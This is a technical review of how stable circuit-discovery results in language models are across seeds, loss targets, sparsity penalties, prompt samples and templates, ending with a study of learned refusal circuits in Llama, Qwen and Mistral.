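In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. They then learned a mask over individual weights for each addition. The network could have used the same adder for both, but the two masks shared few weights.

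To check that the masks had found separate mechanisms, Csordás and colleagues removed each one from the full network. These are the results for the mask that they trained on a + b:

| Network type | Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | mask only | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | everything except the mask | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | mask only | 100% | 1% |
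| Recurrent | everything except the mask | 2% | 100% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 1%. In the recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the mask captured nearly everything needed for a + b and almost nothing needed for c + d. The feedforward network could still solve a fifth of the a + b problems using only the weights outside the mask, so the mask was sufficient but had missed some of what the network could use. That accuracy varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

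Csordás and colleagues say that a preliminary study found mask training to be stable across seeds, and they generally average their results over ten runs. But even if accuracy varied little between runs, the runs could have kept different weights. They also avoid relying on overlap alone, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect, and rely more on what happens when they remove a mask.

*Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) trains masks to find the weights a language model needs to express particular facts. The training objective rewards a mask if removing the weights it selects makes the model lose those facts but keep its other knowledge and its general command of language. This second requirement discourages the general damage that DiscoGP's completeness term can reward.

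The searches succeeded. Once the researchers removed the weights, the models failed to use the missing knowledge even after fine-tuning on tasks that required it. This is good evidence that the models needed those weights to recall the facts, but not that the weights could produce the facts by themselves.

Searching for necessary parts also changes what uniqueness means. The A-or-B model differs from a chain, in which A passes its result to B and the model needs both.

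| Model | Smallest circuits that work alone | Smallest sets whose removal destroys the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | A, or B | A and B together |
| A feeds B | A and B together | A, or B |

Unlike most circuit searches, a search for the smallest necessary set has to find both parallel routes, but it can cut a chain at any link. Two runs of the same search, of either kind, could therefore disagree completely without either being wrong. Running both kinds of search on the same model would help show whether parallel routes or chains cause the disagreement.

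### Controls for circuit studies

Shuffled masks are easy to adapt to circuits. A researcher would keep the number of edges in each layer, choose the edges at random, and test the result without retraining. Most circuits should easily outperform their shuffled versions, because a random 3% of a model's edges will rarely do anything useful. Learned masks on untrained networks would also outperform theirs, so the test shows only that the search chose specific edges, not that the model uses them. A more informative test would replace a few edges at a time and measure how many can be replaced before the circuit stops working.

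Randomising the weights tests whether the model's training matters. The researcher shuffles the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their overall scale, and runs the same mask search. The search has to target the correct answers or the original model's answers, because the shuffled model doesn't give sensible ones. If the search finds an equally small and accurate circuit, the original circuit's accuracy is no evidence of a learned mechanism. If it fails, the test rules out only the most extreme problem, which is that the search creates the whole mechanism itself. The search can still combine useful parts of the trained model in new ways.

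Repeated seeds are most informative when the model stays fixed and the starting values and noise of the search change. The overlap between runs then needs a chance level that takes layers into account. If two circuits keep aₗ and bₗ of the Eₗ edges in layer l, chance gives them

Σ aₗbₗ / Eₗ

shared edges. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 1,000 edges, and two circuits keep 600 edges each. If the edges come from anywhere in the model, chance gives 30 shared edges and an overlap of 2.6%. If both circuits take 300 edges from each of the same two layers, chance gives 180 shared edges and an overlap of 18%.

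The two IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues overlap by 4.1%, compared with 1.9% expected by chance. That chance level is calculated for edges drawn from anywhere in GPT-2. If both searches favoured the same layers, the proper baseline is higher, and the overlap is closer to chance than it appears.

Overlap scores also need to account for differences in circuit size. Csordás and colleagues divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, as well as by the size of the two masks' union. Dividing by the smaller mask gives 1 whenever one mask contains the other, but a very large mask will score highly against almost anything. By this measure, the two CodeLlama circuits that Edge Pruning found overlap by 63%, compared with 35% when dividing by the union.

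## How circuits change with seed, objective, sparsity and data

### Seed and target in learned masks

Edge Pruning normally trains a mask to match the intact model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared this with a looser target that only rewards the right answer. They trained masks with both targets on GPT-2 small, using different seeds.

| Task | Target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Accuracy |
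|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | full output | 0.340 | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| IOI | right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation | full output | 0.344 | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation | right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 99.8% |

The 0.34 is for the least similar pair of runs, so it is consistent with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues found for most pairs.

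An example shows why the looser target allows more circuits. Suppose GPT-2 gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, "John" 0.01 and all other words together 0.29, while a circuit gives 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Mary", it is 0.11 for the circuit and 0.36 for GPT-2, so the search would choose this circuit over a perfect copy of the model. KL divergence, treating the other words as one outcome, is 0.16 for the circuit and 0 for a perfect copy. More sets of edges can put "Mary" ahead of "John" than can also reproduce the probabilities of all the other words.

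The more repeatable circuit isn't necessarily a better account of how GPT-2 chooses the name. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter target makes the search keep edges that preserve the whole output, not just those that perform the task. On IOI, these might include edges that help the model predict that a name or pronoun comes next. The model uses such edges, but they don't help it choose between Mary and John. On the documentation task, the stricter target also produced circuits that were right much less often.

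The stricter target improves the match to the model's outputs, which is the first part of faithfulness. It can't test the second part, because two routes that produce identical outputs have the same loss under either target. A useful check would be to remove each edge from the circuit and from the full model, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, and see whether the effects agree better for one target than the other.

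Circuit size also explains some of the difference. Chance overlap is about 5.6% for the larger documentation circuits and 2.8% for the smaller ones, so the observed overlaps of 0.344 and 0.109 are about six and four times chance. This gap is much smaller than the one between the raw overlaps. On IOI the gap remains large, at about 44 and 13 times chance.

At least on IOI, Edge Pruning seems to draw even the less repeatable circuits from a fairly small pool of edges. The least similar pair has an overlap of 0.064 and shares at least the 35 edges common to all runs, so the two circuits together must contain at least about 550 distinct edges. All the runs together found only 644, so the others added at most about 100. In the seed-only DiscoGP searches, by contrast, the third run alone added 607.

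Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, repeated a learned search on Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. Their switches cover only attention heads and can stay partly on. The search makes the correct text more likely while a small penalty pushes every switch towards 0. A head counts as helpful if its switch stays at 0.5 or above. These are the results for the largest model over ten seeds:

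| Task | Heads helpful in every run | Heads helpful in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Across all the models, about 26% of heads were helpful for syntax. Ten random selections of that size would together cover about 95% of the heads and share almost none, so the syntax circuits are more stable than chance but still vary a lot. For mathematics, about 53% of heads were helpful, and ten random selections of that size would share only about 0.2% of heads, far below the observed 25%.

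Nam and colleagues attribute the wider use of heads in mathematics to the task's difficulty. The length of the target text may also affect stability. The gates have to support every token of a worked solution, and there are many. This could rule out alternative circuits, much as matching the full output does.

### The order in which ACDC visits heads

ACDC, which does not learn a mask, works backwards through the model and removes each edge that affects the output by less than a threshold. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, but ACDC has to test them in some order. Chen and colleagues varied that order and kept the threshold fixed.

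With swapped inputs, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 of 6,951 appeared in all of them. Accuracy was 91% with swapped inputs and 88% with zero ablation.

In the A-or-B model, ACDC would remove whichever part it tested first and keep the other. Because the default order leads to the same choice every time, repeated runs don't reveal that the result depends on the order.

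Redundancy of this kind is probably only part of the explanation. Each removal changes the network slightly, so an edge near the threshold may be kept or removed depending on which edges were removed before it. The circuits also make mistakes on about a tenth of prompts, so some may differ because they approximate the network poorly in different ways.

### Does a stronger penalty return a smaller version of the same circuit?

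A stronger sparsity penalty should give a smaller circuit. If the smaller circuit is a subset of the larger one, the penalty only controls how much detail to include. But the penalty can also lead the search to a different explanation, with components that the larger circuit lacks.

The best circuits at two different sparsity penalties can have no components in common. Suppose components A and B together have a task loss of 0, while a third component, D, has a task loss of 0.1 by itself. At a penalty of 0.05 per component, the total loss is 0.10 for A and B and 0.15 for D, so the search should return A and B. At a penalty of 0.15, the totals are 0.30 and 0.25, so it should return D.

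Nobody seems to have tested directly how often this happens with learned masks. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) comes close, since it trained masks at several penalties. The smallest mask that scored well on both of its tests had about ten components. But two masks can have similar accuracy whether or not one contains the other. Haider and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each task and model after a few preliminary runs, using weights between 0.7 and 0.95. Differences between two of their circuits could therefore come from the penalty as well as the task.

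Nam and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They first trained the gates without a penalty, then started two separate training runs from the result, one with a penalty that pushed the gates towards 1 and one with a penalty that pushed them towards 0. Both runs started from the same point so that any differences would come from the penalty and not from the path of the search.

Their classification covers heads that are on in both versions, off in both, or on only when the penalty favours staying on. It has no category for heads that are on only when the penalty favours turning off, though a different circuit would require such heads. The classification therefore assumes that the sparser version is roughly a subset of the denser one. The shared starting point also makes a subset more likely, so the results don't show what independent searches at two penalties would return.

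*Circuit Condensation* (2026) measured how much circuits from three seeds nest inside one another, but it trains the model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, so its results do not concern masks on fixed weights. On IOI, the median overlap was 0.53, yet about 93% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one. These figures are consistent with the larger circuit being about 1.7 times the size of the smaller one, so a moderate overlap can come mostly from a difference in size. Across the four tasks, 89% to 95% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one.

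Attribution methods often produce nested circuits because of how they select edges. A method that scores every edge once and keeps the highest-scoring ones will always return a top 100 that lies inside its top 200, whether or not the model has one mechanism.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) studied attribution graphs, which link a model's learned features instead of its heads and MLP blocks. The method prunes each graph with one threshold for features and another for the connections between them. Tightening both thresholds together gave nested circuits, as expected. Parekh then tightened one threshold while loosening the other, so that one setting kept few features but many of their connections and another did the reverse. Across nine such settings, the average overlap between circuits was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B.

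Each comparison used a single graph for a single prompt, so the differences came entirely from the thresholds, not from the seed or a new sample of data. In a separate analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges survived every setting. Because the settings were nested, this means only that the tightest circuit was one fortieth the size of the loosest.

### Resampling the prompts

There is little evidence on how learned masks change with new samples of data. The two CodeLlama searches changed the prompt format as well as the sample. Sample size could easily matter, since Haider and colleagues used only 200 training prompts for IOI and 150 for each of two other tasks. The detailed studies of how data affects circuits all examine methods that do not train a mask.

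Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how each edge in GPT-2 small affects the answer on individual prompts. They replaced one edge's value with its value from a contrast prompt (a swapped input) and measured how the answer changed. These exact effects varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. EAP's estimates of them often had a standard deviation larger than the mean.

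Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is c times the mean, the average over n independent prompts has a relative error of about

c / √n.

With 100 prompts, that is 5% for c = 0.5 and 10% for c = 1. If c doubles, the method needs four times as many prompts for the same precision. The final step keeps only the edges above a cut-off, so a small error can add or remove an edge that is close to the cut-off.

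Méloux and colleagues measured the result with EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the contrast prompt and the original. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. They made 100 resampled datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others were missing.

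| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust than its individual edges. But new prompts also add sampling noise. If the datasets were the same size, new prompts should cause about as much variation as resampling, so the gap between the first two rows needs another explanation. The last row is not fully comparable either, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task.

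The circuit also depends on the contrast prompt. In another experiment, the contrast prompt was the original text with random noise added to its embedding, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Changing the noise strength also changes the question being studied, because the edges that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that matter when most of the sentence is unreadable.

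The lowest overlaps in the study came from changing the method's settings. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit overlapped with the most typical circuit by only 0.071. The two had nine and six edges and shared one. These low overlaps are weak evidence about the model, because all seven circuits in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and so may not describe it well.

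Chen and colleagues ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names, and got different circuits. The overlap between circuits fell as they kept more edges, whereas chance overlap rises with circuit size. This suggests that the highest-scoring edges are fairly stable and that the names mainly affect lower-scoring ones. The circuits also performed poorly on the task, so their differences are better evidence of noise in EAP than of several good circuits in GPT-2.

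Circuits of learned features give similar results. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two samples of contrasting examples for Gemma-2-2B, and the edges of the two resulting circuits overlapped by 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.77 for a second task.

### A better score reduces some of the variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG calculates its scores. Both EAP-IG and their alternative, CEAP, move the input in small steps from the contrast prompt to the original. At each step they measure the gradient g, which is how strongly the answer responds to the value a on an edge. They combine these measurements differently:

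EAP-IG score = (total change in a) × (average of g over the steps)

CEAP score = sum over the steps of (g at that step × change in a during that step).

Suppose a rises by 0.9 in the first step, when g is 0.1, and by 0.1 in the second, when g is 2. The edge's contribution to the answer is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1.05 = 1.05, because it computes the score as if a had changed by the same amount in both steps.

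Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up, CEAP always gives the higher score to the branch whose replacement would change the output more. EAP-IG can rank them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, as they often do in a transformer.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task. They did this for four models and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and matched the model about equally well. Some of the variation in EAP-IG's circuits therefore comes from the score rather than the model.

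### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits still vary with the prompt template, even with a better score. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and the year task, and in Pythia-160M.

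The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing does not necessarily conflict with this, because that figure excludes subject–verb agreement, the task with the clearest split, and comes from scores averaged over whole datasets, not from circuits for single prompts.

Averaging can hide a split between templates. If half the prompts use one circuit and half use another, averaging halves every edge's score, and the cut-off keeps the strongest edges from both. The resulting circuit can be stable from sample to sample even if GPT-2 doesn't use that combination of edges on any prompt. Wu and colleagues applied a circuit from one prompt to another prompt. It should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs.

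They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes further than the evidence, because the number of groups matters, and endless templates could still fall into a few groups, as they did here.

Models trained with sparse weights still used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues found this when they tested the models of Gao and colleagues on two coding tasks, closing a quotation and choosing between "else" and "elif". Overlap between templates increased as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between the circuits for the two tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

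### Noise or real alternatives

Méloux and colleagues distinguish between an unstable estimate and a circuit that the evidence can't identify. More data or a better method can stabilize an estimate, but if several circuits meet the criteria equally well, even unlimited data won't single one out.

Consider two edges with average effects of 1.00 and 1.05. Suppose each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the circuit has room for only one of the edges. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge scores higher in 36% of samples. That falls to 13% with 1,000 prompts and about 0.02% with 10,000. But if the two edges are interchangeable and have exactly the same average effect, each is equally likely to be chosen, however many prompts the researcher uses.

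If overlap between circuits keeps rising as the sample grows, at least some of the variation is noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in vision transformers, using a search that removes edges one at a time, like ACDC. For each class of image, they found 20 circuits at each of five sample sizes, from 8 images to 128. Average overlap rose with each increase in sample size. At 128 images, it was between 0.6 and 0.8, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class.

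Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining differences as real redundancy in the model. They may be right, but overlap was still rising at 128 images, the largest sample they tried. Differences that remained after overlap stopped rising would be better evidence of redundancy. They also acknowledge that small differences early in the search can compound.

Combining many runs can remove much more of the variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reran a search on 1,000 versions of a dataset, each with some of the data deleted, and combined the results. Repeating this process with 40 seeds for 100 image classes gave an average overlap of 0.973. This high overlap doesn't imply that the model has only one circuit. If each run on the A-or-B model returned A or B at random, each part would appear in about half the runs. A rule that kept anything found in at least 40% of runs would almost always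 return both parts, and a 60% rule would almost always return neither.

The pattern of overlaps between pairs of runs can also help show whether the runs found distinct circuits. If runs differ only in a few borderline edges, most pairs should overlap by a similar amount. If they found two distinct circuits, some pairs should overlap a lot and others very little. Méloux and colleagues saw more than one peak in the distribution of overlaps in some of their results for GPT-2 small, though they note that a few borderline edges could also cause this. The split between templates is clearer because the groups correspond to a known difference in the prompts.

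Learned masks can produce different circuits from the same prompts when the seed changes, so sampling noise can't explain the overlap of 0.064 between Edge Pruning runs. The search may sometimes stop too early, or several circuits may have almost the same loss. Comparing final losses and running the searches for longer would help to distinguish these explanations. The second explanation has more support, because searches that penalised reuse found accurate circuits with even less overlap than circuits from different seeds.

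## Whether different circuits compute the same thing

If repeated searches return different circuits that do the same job in the same way, their low overlap matters little, and a researcher can study any one of them. But if the circuits behave differently on new inputs, a conclusion drawn from one may not hold for another or for the model.

Circuits can be the same in accuracy, in their output on each prompt, or in how they work. Two circuits can have equal accuracy but fail on different prompts. They can also give the same output on every prompt and still work differently, as circuits A and B do in the A-or-B model. Makou and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this question, but they mainly measured accuracy and used ACDC, which doesn't learn a mask.

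### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word. They kept this rule fixed but drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, centred on about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of training text. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency.

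Three ACDC runs per condition, each with new words, gave 75 circuits. An edge that is switched off takes its value from a prompt that ends in random words, so it carries no information about repetition. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model left accuracy below 0.5%.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
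|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Most of the variation was between circuits for the same band, and changing the band lowered the overlap only slightly. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the prompts from another extraction as on those from its own.

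### The transfer test

If the circuits for rare words contained machinery specific to those words, that machinery should help less with common ones. To test this, Makou and colleagues started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added more edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. In the smallest model, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points, so 81% transferred.

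The difference is 2.3 points in both models. The percentage is higher in the larger model mainly because its starting core was so weak that any working circuit would show a large gain.

Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band. But the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuits, and edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing in their other measurements. The added edges therefore seem to include everything in a circuit outside the core, so the test is well suited to checking whether whole circuits transfer but not to studying the rarest edges.

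Transfer was also lopsided in the 1.4B model, which can't be seen from the averages. Circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer ones, compared with an average of about 83% for the rarer bands' own circuits. Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being somewhat larger, which is probably right. Even so, the 11-point loss is a real difference in what the smaller circuits can do.

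The researchers made 15 comparisons for each model. They calculate that these gave an 80% chance of detecting an average own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. A circuit that always failed on some group making up 1% of the prompts could go undetected.

They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models, and they attribute it to the ablation because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. That comparison is fair in the 160M model, but in the three largest models the circuits hardly worked under zero ablation, so there was almost nothing to compare. With average ablation, the own-band advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, larger than before but too variable to be statistically significant. There may still be a small true advantage.

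A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit transferred, and only one of the five models showed a significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points.

### The edges that most circuits share

The edges common to all five conditions retained 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues then kept edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, this recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the common edges.

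So the edges found in only one or two conditions are mostly dispensable. Other measurements support this. Only about 1% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three extractions. In an EAP-IG ranking of all edges, 59% to 84% of the condition-specific edges fell outside a top-scoring set of the same size as the ACDC circuit, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges found in every condition. Most of the unstable edges therefore seem to be borderline.

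The strict core also contains parts of a copying mechanism known from earlier research. In this mechanism, some heads record which word came before each word, and later heads use that record to find the previous occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the 1.4B model, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer.

This is good evidence that the circuits share a mechanism, but they already had a lot in common. Their lowest average overlap, 0.37, is about 26 times the chance level. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found with learned masks overlap by only 0.04, and the result may not hold for pairs that overlap so little.

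### Testing edges or components

Most tests of circuits keep every outgoing edge of any component that has a selected edge, which can make a broken circuit look nearly perfect.

If a circuit includes an attention head only because of its edge to one later head, the component-level test also restores the earlier head's connections to everything else downstream. In Pythia-1.4B, a component has about 200 outgoing edges on average, so the test would treat a core of 600 edges that touches 100 components as a circuit of roughly 20,000 edges.

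Makou and colleagues found that the strict core in the 1.4B model had an accuracy of 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with all the outgoing edges of its components. This is the 85-point gap mentioned earlier. In the 70M model, the gap was 22 points.

Component-level tests also make different circuits look interchangeable. If two circuits use the same components but connect them differently, the test restores the missing connections in both and so compares two nearly identical networks. The transfer tests above avoid this problem by keeping only the selected edges. A mask trained on components doesn't specify which edges matter, so a component-level test is appropriate for it.

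### Swapping internal activations

Accuracy can't show whether two circuits reach an answer in the same way, so Makou and colleagues also ran a model on two prompts and copied the residual stream at the first prompt's last token into the run on the second. They then checked whether the output changed to the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, copying at the best layer changed the answer this way at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Copying between bands worked as often as copying within a band, to within 0.4 percentage points.

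The best layer was usually late, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, and swaps in the first few layers had no effect. By the late layers the model has largely computed its answer, so the swap mostly shows that models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words. The swaps were also in the full models, not in the circuits. They are evidence that the model treats the bands alike, but two circuits for the same band could still differ in how they work.

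### A control with two known rules

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test can detect differences, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

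The researchers then ran ACDC and the transfer test on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The procedure can evidently detect a large difference. But these two rules give different answers, so accuracy is bound to fall when a circuit for one is tested on the other. In the A-or-B model, where two routes give the same answer, each circuit would pass the transfer test perfectly. The control therefore omits the case that matters most for repeated searches, where two mechanisms agree on all the usual prompts.

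### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. That sounds high, but accurate circuits agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If two circuits each have accuracy p and err independently, they agree on

p² + (1 − p)²

of the prompts. The average accuracy of the circuits was 87.9% in the 1.4B model and 96.4% in the 410M model, which gives expected agreement of 79% and 93%. The observed range is almost exactly what independent mistakes would produce.

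Makou and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The lower same-band figure is odd. Same-band circuits came from different samples of prompts, and if the researchers scored each circuit on its own sample, the comparison would pair unrelated prompts and kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were. But even 0.27 is weak agreement. The probabilities that circuits gave to the right answer were more consistent, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.77, so the circuits tend to give the right answer a higher probability on the same prompts.

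The intact models made few mistakes on this task, so most of the circuits' errors are failures to reproduce the model. The circuits are interchangeable in average accuracy but much less so on individual prompts. This makes the study easier to reconcile with Mahale, whose attribution circuits for IOI had a kappa of 0.015.

### Stable steering vectors from unstable circuits

*CircuitSteer* appears to offer a different kind of reassurance. It links learned features in successive layers if they are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions, and keeps the 30 links most specific to a behaviour. It averages the directions of the linked features at each layer to produce a steering vector, which researchers can add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

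Resampling the data gave circuits whose edges overlapped by only 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. Their steering vectors still had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, respectively, and affected behaviour similarly.

Much of this stability comes from the averaging. Suppose one circuit links feature A to C and B to D, while another links A to D and B to C. They share no edges, but their steering vectors are identical because they contain the same features. Even circuits with no features in common can give similar vectors. If each has ten features at a layer, and any two of the twenty have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 30/37, or 0.81. A stable vector is useful for steering, but it doesn't establish that two circuits pass information along the same path.

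The high overlaps also depend on which circuits one compares. Two resampled sycophancy circuits, apparently the same pair, overlapped with the circuit from the original data by only 0.22 on average, yet their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the original vector and reduced sycophancy by about as much as the original did. When the researchers instead kept the sycophantic examples and drew new contrasting ones, the edge overlap was almost the same, at 0.20, but the cosine similarity fell to 0.45 and most of the effect disappeared, so edge overlap alone could not have predicted which circuit would still work.

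### Why the results conflict

The choice of test prompts probably explains most of the disagreement. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the layout, so any rule that works in one band should work in the others. For example, the answer is always the sixth word, so a circuit that simply copied that word would pass the transfer test in every band, though nothing suggests that the circuits do this. Drori's learned masks looked equally good until the test prompts included cases where a coincidence in the training data no longer held, and then circuits from different seeds gave opposite answers.

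Whether different circuits compute the same thing also depends on the task. Copying has one well-known mechanism in these models, so the circuits for it were unlikely to compute different things. Subject–verb agreement is more revealing because two studies of it seem to disagree. Makou and colleagues used a single sentence template and found broad transfer, while Wu and colleagues used several templates and found two groups of circuits that shared almost no edges. The results may well differ because a model uses one mechanism for all the nouns in a template and another for a different template.

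The search method could also contribute. ACDC accepts only removals that change the output little, while a learned mask, depending on its target, may move the output further from the model's normal behaviour. That would make learned circuits more likely to differ in what they compute, but nobody has compared the two methods using the same model and prompts to check this. Makou and colleagues list a replication with learned masks as future work.

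### A decisive test for learned masks

Such a test would hold the model and training prompts fixed and could go as follows:

1. Train about twenty masks with different starting values and noise, and another twenty with a penalty for reusing edges. Keep those that match the intact model's output equally well on held-out prompts.
2. Write new prompts on which plausible rules give different answers. For copying, this could mean moving the repeated words so that the answer is no longer always sixth.
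3. Run each circuit on these prompts with only its own edges on. Compare its preference for each answer with the model's preference, prompt by prompt, instead of counting right answers.
4. Swap activations between prompts at early and middle layers, in each circuit and in the full model. If a circuit works the way the model does, the same swap should change both answers in the same way.
5. Repeat everything on a model built with one route to the answer and on another built with two.

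The last step adds a control that the existing work lacks by testing whether the procedure can distinguish two routes that would agree on ordinary prompts. If it could not, a finding that learned circuits are interchangeable would be weak evidence that they compute the same thing.

Comparing the circuits with the full model in steps 3 and 4 is just as important as comparing them with one another. Twenty masks trained on the same prompts might all learn the same shortcut, in which case their circuits would behave alike on the new prompts but differently from the model.

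## Tests on refusal and other safety behaviour

Nobody has run such a test on refusal. The closest study is *SafeEvo* (October 2026), in which Yu and colleagues learned masks on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three language models with seven to eight billion parameters each. For Mistral, they used a version that could already follow instructions, because the plain one did not reliably handle the prompt format. *SafeEvo* calls all three models pretrained-only, meaning trained to predict text with no further training, which is not quite accurate for Mistral.

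### How SafeEvo searches

Each switch controls one neuron, which here means one row of one of the three weight matrices in an MLP block. Attention heads have no switches, so they all stay on even when a circuit runs "alone". The circuits keep under 1% of the neurons, but in Llama the attention heads contain about a sixth of all the weights.

The search used 100 prompts, all harmful, each paired with a written refusal and a written answer. The loss falls when the circuit alone produces the refusals, when the rest of the model does not refuse, and when the circuit has fewer neurons. The loss does not measure how closely the circuit matches the intact model's own responses.

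The search was also short, lasting two passes over the prompts, or 50 updates. Every switch started at a score of 0.2 and counted as on while its score was above 0. After training, Yu and colleagues ranked the neurons by score, much as an attribution method would, and kept the top 10,376 in Llama, 9,972 in Qwen and 7,677 in Mistral. The lowest score they kept was between 0.47 and 0.50, well above 0, so the final circuits may leave out many neurons that were on during training.

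### Independent searches and inherited circuits

Yu and colleagues ran independent searches for refusal circuits on a single checkpoint (a saved version) of Llama and found an average overlap of 0.26 between the circuits. They conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, but they do not say how many searches the average covers or how the searches differed.

If the searches used the settings recorded for the main circuits, a new seed changed only the order of the 100 prompts, because every switch started at the same value and the method adds no noise. Mondorf and colleagues got five identical masks from a similar set-up, but they trained for much longer. Prompt order can matter far more in a search that stops after 50 updates, so some of the disagreement between refusal circuits could come from stopping early. Running the same searches for longer would show whether the overlap rises.

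Yu and colleagues also tracked the circuit while training Llama to refuse harmful requests. At each checkpoint, they started the search from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between neighbouring circuits was 0.98 at first and fell to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. They interpret the decline as a gradual change in the model's refusal circuit.

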